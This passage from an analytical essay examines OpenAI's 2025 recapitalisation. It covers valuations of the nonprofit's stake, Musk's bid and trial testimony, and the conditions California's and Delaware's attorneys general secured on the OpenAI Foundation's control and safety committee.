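But the law does not forbid such a sale. As Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* points out, a nonprofit may sell stock in a company it owns if it can argue that having the money now would serve its purpose better. Chan Loui was less absolute in November 2024 than she later became. The nonprofit had reported about $19 million in assets for 2022 and was supposed to govern a company worth $157 billion. She thought the nonprofit's directors might reasonably conclude that they could not make such a company follow the nonprofit's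 purpose and should take a fair payment and leave.

This is awkward for the UCLA scholars, who had argued since January 2024 that the board's control was fragile. The more fragile that control was, the less the nonprofit would lose by selling it. But investors were making their money conditional on a restructuring, which suggests they thought the nonprofit's rights had some value.

### Putting a price on it

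A sale by the nonprofit would include at least its rights in OpenAI's intellectual property, its control, and its claim on profits above the caps. By November 2024, Chan Loui had heard estimates ranging from $37 billion, for the intellectual property, to about $80 billion, roughly half of the company's valuation.

The claim on profits is the strangest of the three because its value depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks an extraordinary success is. Investors and employees came first, and Wiblin had heard estimates of between $200 billion and $1 trillion for the point at which the nonprofit would start to collect. At the higher figure, if OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion, the nonprofit's claim would be worth nothing. If OpenAI instead had a 99% chance of making nothing and a 1% chance of making $100 trillion, the claim would be worth about $1 trillion, before any discount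 for the wait, even though the nonprofit would almost certainly receive nothing. Chan Loui noticed that investors wanted the caps removed, which suggests that they did not think such a success far-fetched.

Control is also hard to price. According to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*, the premium for a controlling stake is typically 20% to 30% of a company's value but can reach 70%. For a company worth $300 billion, that is $60 billion to $210 billion, a range too wide to be much help to a board. Ordinary premiums also reflect what control is worth to someone who wants to make money, not to a charity that wants to be able to stop something dangerous.

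Horwitz's work on hospitals gave the group reason to expect a low price. Chan Loui said that some of the foundations formed when health organisations became for-profit are large, but that Horwitz thinks they should have received a lot more.

### Musk's $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets and promised to match any higher bid. Earlier reports suggested that the nonprofit would get $30 billion to $40 billion. Aprill told The New York Times, in *Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI* (2025), that the board had a duty to sell at fair market value and that the offer appeared to set that value very high. If the board accepted less from OpenAI's own for-profit arm, it might have to explain why to state regulators. She called the bid "an enormous complication for the current plan".

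Chan Loui told Fortune (2025) that once an organisation has said it is considering a sale, it must at least consider unsolicited offers, though it does not have to accept them. She told 80,000 Hours that the directors could also weigh whether Musk had the money and what would happen to the charitable purpose, though Musk had said he wanted the nonprofit to return to its original purpose. Altman immediately and publicly refused the offer, although the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board. *Musk Complicates OpenAI's Plan* reports that the board also rejected it.

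The bid is imperfect evidence of fair market value. Musk was suing OpenAI and ran a competitor, so he had reasons to bid high that an ordinary buyer would not have had, and a bidder who expects a refusal risks little. But the price was not obviously too high. It was about 62% of OpenAI's valuation the previous autumn and 37% of the $260 billion valuation at which SoftBank was then discussing an investment. Chan Loui thought the bid might be too low at that later valuation.

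### What the nonprofit received

In the October 2025 recapitalisation, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, so nobody had to pay it for giving up control. It gave up its claim on profits above the caps in exchange for ordinary shares and a right to more shares later.

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, and Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's 27% at around $135 billion. Both figures imply a company worth $500 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, reports from a tax filing that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025. Those rights are a warrant and are not included in the 26%. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive the extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15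 years. The warrant therefore replaces some of the nonprofit's old claim on extraordinary success.

Later figures for the Foundation's percentage are less certain. A table of shareholdings that leaked in April 2026 put it at 25.8%, but The VC Corner notes that the table is labeled "estimated/reconstructed". The true figure may be lower, because investors who put $122 billion into a company worth $852 billion afterwards get about 14% of it. A shareholder who began with 26% and bought nothing would end up with about 22%, worth some $190 billion. At the trial in May, a lawyer for Microsoft used a figure of $200 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports a further round in November. At that valuation, even a 20% stake would be worth $250 billion.

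OpenAI's later growth does not show whether the nonprofit received fair market value, which depends on what informed parties would have agreed in October 2025. If the nonprofit received too little, growth has made its loss larger. For example, if the right share had been 36% rather than 26%, the missing ten points would have been worth $50 billion on the day of the deal and, ignoring dilution, $125 billion at the November 2026 valuation.

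Being paid in shares can also leave a charity short of cash. Chan Loui compared a charity paid only in stock to an heir "waiting for the other person to die". The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and made $41 million in grants that year. The problem has since eased. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reports that over eight months the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars.

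### The experts at trial

The jury in *Musk v. Altman* heard law professors argue about some of these issues. Musk's expert was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists three professors on OpenAI's side: Daniel Hemel of New York University, John Coates of Harvard, and Peter Frumkin of Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania. Musk's lawyers called the three repetitive and asked the judge to allow only one.

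Schizer testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in two deals, Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 recapitalisation, without adequately evaluating what it got in return. His opinions rested on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft's lawyer asked him whether OpenAI could not pursue any part of its mission for lack of money. Schizer answered that it could have had more money if the board had done its job. That was the right answer, because a charity is entitled to a fair price even if it could manage on less.

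Hemel found that 92 of the 100 largest American charities have for-profit subsidiaries, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. He added that a subsidiary can be larger than its parent, as with the trust that runs a school in Pennsylvania and owns the Hershey chocolate company. In most of his examples, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has. These are good reasons to think a charity may own a business, but the UCLA scholars never said otherwise. Chan Loui was worried about the size of the outside investment. In most of the cases she had seen, the charity owned all or nearly all of the business and kept the profit. Hemel's survey also doesn't show whether the nonprofit got a fair price.

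Coates said that Schizer was repeatedly wrong and gave some opinions without any quantitative analysis. The second criticism is fair on price, since nobody can show that a charity lost significant value without estimating that value. It does less to weaken Schizer's other point, that the board should have made such an estimate itself.

Musk's side estimated the defendants' gains. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al* names his damages expert as C. Paul Wazzan and gives a range of $25 billion to $134 billion, while Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that worked for OpenAI, gives $79 billion to $135 billion. Ilya Strebulaev, a finance professor at Stanford, wrote a rebuttal for OpenAI, and the economist Jonathan Arnold wrote one for Microsoft. Compass Lexecon mentions no competing estimate from either of them, and the verdict cut the remedies hearing short.

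Wazzan estimated what OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongly gained, not what the nonprofit should have received. The nonprofit owns roughly a quarter of the for-profit company, so if the money had gone to the nonprofit, as Musk asked, it would in effect have borne roughly a quarter of whatever that company paid it.

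## What did the attorneys general secure, and does it protect the charity?

Two state officials had more power over OpenAI's restructuring than Musk did. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in the state. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI does both.

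Each attorney general could investigate, negotiate or object. TechRepublic's *'Catastrophic' Stakes* noted that they could also sue to block the plan or impose costly conditions. According to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, OpenAI had to complete its transition by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round. A lawsuit might therefore have cost OpenAI that money even if the states eventually lost.

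### How the first plan fell

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert. Bonta's office wrote to the company on 6 December. CalMatters, a Californian news site, reported that the letter cited clauses in OpenAI's articles of incorporation that dedicate its assets "irrevocably" to its charitable purpose. The office asked how OpenAI planned to restructure, how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what its assets were worth.

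*Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (Law360, 2025) reports that Jennings disclosed her investigation in a brief to the court hearing Musk's case. Musk's side welcomed the investigation but said it came too late and could not protect the plaintiffs' interests, according to *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (Mealey's, 2025). The objection about the plaintiffs' interests was irrelevant because an attorney general acts for the public, not for a donor.

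On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked Bonta to sue. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) drew on the UCLA scholars' paper of January 2024. The petitioners accepted that the 2019 structure was technically lawful, because the nonprofit's board controlled the business, but argued that the failed dismissal of Altman showed the board could not use that control. They also argued that removing the open-source commitment from the charter was an illegal diversion of assets. They wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charitable assets and move them to one or more nonprofits independent of OpenAI.

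Their model came from health care in the 1990s. After Blue Cross of California transferred assets to a for-profit subsidiary, it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

The open letter *Not for Private Gain* followed two weeks later. Goldman (2025), in Fortune, counted more than 30 signatories, nine of them former OpenAI employees. The signatories objected to moving control of AGI from a charity to a for-profit enterprise, so they wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge, whereas the earlier petitioners had given up on its board.

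California refused to join Musk's suit. In a letter dated 14 April, Bonta's office told Musk that he had not shown how joining would benefit the public, and that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Musk had led a $97.4 billion bid for those assets two months earlier. His lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its nonprofit structure. That may be true, but the office had good reason not to join a suit brought by a competitor who had just tried to buy the charity's assets. The office also kept its own investigation open.

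On 5 May OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, a phrase too general to show how close the states came to suing. Chan Loui called the reversal a "great result" but stressed that the details mattered.

A follow-up letter from Not For Private Gain that month addressed one of those details, the states' power to enforce the mission. The nonprofit managed the old for-profit arm, which had to put the mission first, so the states could hold the whole business to the mission through the nonprofit's board. They would not have had that power over a standard public benefit corporation.

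### OpenAI's reply to the petition

On 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), telling Bonta it was "just not true" that the nonprofit would lose control. They were right by then, because ten days earlier OpenAI had abandoned the plan under which it would have. The petitioners had described that plan correctly in April.

OpenAI's more durable argument was about what the charity owns. OpenAI said the nonprofit's main assets are its financial interests in the for-profit arm. By its account, the nonprofit moved other assets there in 2019 in exchange for a capped stake, at a fair market value based on an independent valuation, and nobody had diverted any of this to private purposes. OpenAI also argued that the health care precedents did not apply because they relied on California statutes about nonprofits that run health facilities.

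The point about the statutes is good and may help explain why the states negotiated instead of trying to force a transfer like the Blue Cross one. The argument about assets is incomplete, because the charity could still lose by exchanging its financial interests for ordinary shares on poor terms, even if nobody had diverted them.

OpenAI also compared itself to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company behind the Firefox browser. But Fried and Reiter point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that the Mozilla Foundation owns its company outright, so there are no outside investors whose interests could conflict with the mission.

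While talks were going well, OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue about how far California's authority reached or whether Delaware law should apply instead. California therefore obtained a contract without having to test its jurisdiction over the restructuring in court.

### The agreements of October 2025

The contract is a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025), dated 27 October. Jennings announced a "Statement of No Objection" on similar conditions the next day. The main terms are as follows:

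- **Mission.** The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only that mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- **Board appointments.** The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, through a special class of shares called Class N, and it can remove them. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets.
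- **Safety committee.** The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- **Independence.** Most of the PBC's directors must be independent of management. Within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
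- **Notice to the states.** California must receive 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in its own rights or a move out of the state. Delaware receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The PBC must also give the nonprofit the staff, technology and research access it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

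California also obtained OpenAI's commitment to keep both headquarters in the state, which makes it easier for the state's charity regulator to supervise OpenAI. The memorandum, however, opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, which have little to do with charity law.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with the earlier structure and with the plan OpenAI dropped. The comparison below follows that one but omits the financial terms.

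| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's vote | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| What can the states oversee? | The nonprofit's management of the business | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers, and compliance with the agreements |
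| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No special right |

The group calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but a "significant downgrade" from the old structure. That seems right, since the states recovered much of what OpenAI had proposed to take away but still left the nonprofit with less than it had before.

The PBC must publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its legal charter, as its guide to carrying out the mission. The principles include a promise to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the document a key concession, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not legally binding on the PBC because it does not appear in the certificate of incorporation.

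### What the PBC's directors owe, and to whom

Outside safety and security, the PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the mission. Critics consider this a weaker duty than the old one, and Delaware's statute supports their view. A director meets this duty by making an informed, disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and until the company is publicly listed, those suing must own at least 2% of the shares.

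Horwitz was more favourable, and thought key provisions of the agreements make the mission guide the company's operations. The best evidence for this is the rule that directors must ignore profit on safety questions, along with the nonprofit's power to appoint directors. How much the rule covers depends on what counts as a safety question. Not For Private Gain regrets that it does not expressly extend to matters such as lobbying, where profit may also conflict with the mission. The group adds that a September 2024 document, which OpenAI has not published, apparently sets out the safety committee's powers.

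Fried and Reiter, two corporate-law scholars at Harvard, expect the rule to reach further, because many AI projects raise some safety issue. They also find that the balancing duty gives investors little protection. Directors could give profit a weight of only 20% and still comply. Other directors could favour profit almost as heavily as these directors favour the mission. Because the duty does not specify whether the mission or the money comes first, the choice of directors matters more than the duty's wording.

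### The same people on both boards

In December 2025 the nonprofit had eight directors, including Altman, and all but Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The agreements require a second director to leave the PBC's board, but the other six can still serve on both. The nonprofit can dismiss the PBC's directors, but most of those voting on a dismissal would be voting on themselves or their colleagues.

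*Not For Private Gain* concludes that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power over appointments is effectively meaningless. In a CalMatters article that LAist republished as *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told the same reporter that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the safety committee. He thought the committee's effect would depend on who sat on it and how close they were to OpenAI.

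The agreements address the conflict mainly through annual training on directors' duties to each board. Training may help a conscientious director remember which role he is in, but it does not restrain one who favors the company. The requirement for an independent majority is not much stronger, because the PBC's own board decides whether a director has a relationship that could compromise his judgment. OpenAI had earlier counted people as independent despite their investments in its business partners.

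The Foundation's charitable work creates a further conflict. OpenAI has announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to technical work on making society resilient to AI. Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation might avoid funding valuable safety research that could expose risks in OpenAI's models. That would be almost the opposite of the monitoring role that Chan Loui and Horwitz had proposed for a nonprofit without control of the company.

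The PBC's other shareholders can also remove up to a third of its directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain warns that they could use this power against directors they think take the mission too seriously. Fried and Reiter answer that the power matters little, because the Foundation can immediately appoint a replacement of its choice. Their argument is stronger, though a director who wants to keep the job may still try not to provoke a vote.

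### Too little or too much

Fried and Reiter find the structure created in 2025 very similar to that of 2019, apart from the lost profit caps, and do not think the restructuring stripped the nonprofit of power. Directors who choose their own successors still control the business, and investors still cannot remove them. Critics usually say that such directors will do too little for the mission. Fried and Reiter argue that they might also do too much, harming investors and defeating their own purpose.

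They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. Unilever faced boycotts, divestment and lawsuits, and in 2022 it gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal, which endangered investors' money and ended with Altman back in charge and several safety-minded researchers gone.

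Two cases are a small sample, and the board's failure to keep Altman out also supports the opposite worry, that such directors have too little power. Fried and Reiter themselves doubt that the present directors will attempt anything similar soon. OpenAI presumably chose them to behave differently, and if they blocked a project, its engineers could take the work to a rival. The directors also decide how the Foundation spends its money, so they have a reason to want the company to earn more.

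In the short run, Fried and Reiter agree with the critics that the directors may put profit first. They expect the risk of another crisis to grow over decades, as new people join the board and circumstances change. They take no position on whether society is better off with such directors. When they wrote, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could remove the trustees who appointed most of its board. OpenAI's investors have no such power, which protects the charity.

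### Enforcement since the deal

Jennings said after the deal that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Her best case would be against the nonprofit's directors, who must use their powers for the mission. In principle, Delaware or California could act if those directors kept a PBC director who was undermining the mission, or if the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. Under the memorandum, California can take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the parties set no penalties for a breach.

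A state also has to notice the breach, and Chan Loui had warned that attorneys general might lack the staff and money for a case of this size. The agreements partly address her concern. Bonta's office can meet with members of the nonprofit's board twice a year and with senior PBC staff every quarter. California can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review transactions that require the 21 days' notice, so it has to pay for routine supervision itself.

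The right to notice also doesn't let California's attorney general veto a change. The nonprofit keeps control only as long as it holds its Class N shares, and its board may decide to give them up. The attorney general would presumably get advance notice of that as a change of control, and would then have three weeks to persuade the board or prepare a lawsuit.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was an attempt to do so, but its failure helps Weissman's case more than it hurts it. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said that the states could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct through a "hastily arranged deal". Jennings's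 review was not hasty, since it lasted more than a year and she was advised by an outside law firm and the investment bank Moelis. California did not claim to clear OpenAI of Musk's accusations, and the memorandum expressly leaves other litigation unaffected.

*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* is the harshest academic assessment. Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission on its latest tax form. He argues that the board has abandoned safety and that the attorneys general let it happen. He would have preferred something like the insurer Health Net's 1992 conversion, in which regulators required 80% of the equity to go to a foundation.

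Ebrahim is mistaken that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control by holding only 26% of the shares. Its power to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares, not from the size of its stake. The legal purpose clause does mention safety, but only to say that the corporation "may" support efforts to develop the technology safely, so Ebrahim is right that it gives a court little to enforce. The rule on safety decisions fills some of the gap, but it requires directors to follow a mission that does not itself mandate safety.

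In April 2026, weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). It also accused him of trying to "usurp" their authority by challenging a restructuring they had approved, as MLex reported in *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition*.

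The Foundation has begun to make large grants, but these do not test its independence as delaying a profitable model would. The deadline for having a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board was in late October 2026. Fried and Reiter think that if the Foundation's directors let profit come first, the attorneys general may lack the will, the means or the political clout to stop them, and nobody else could do much about it.
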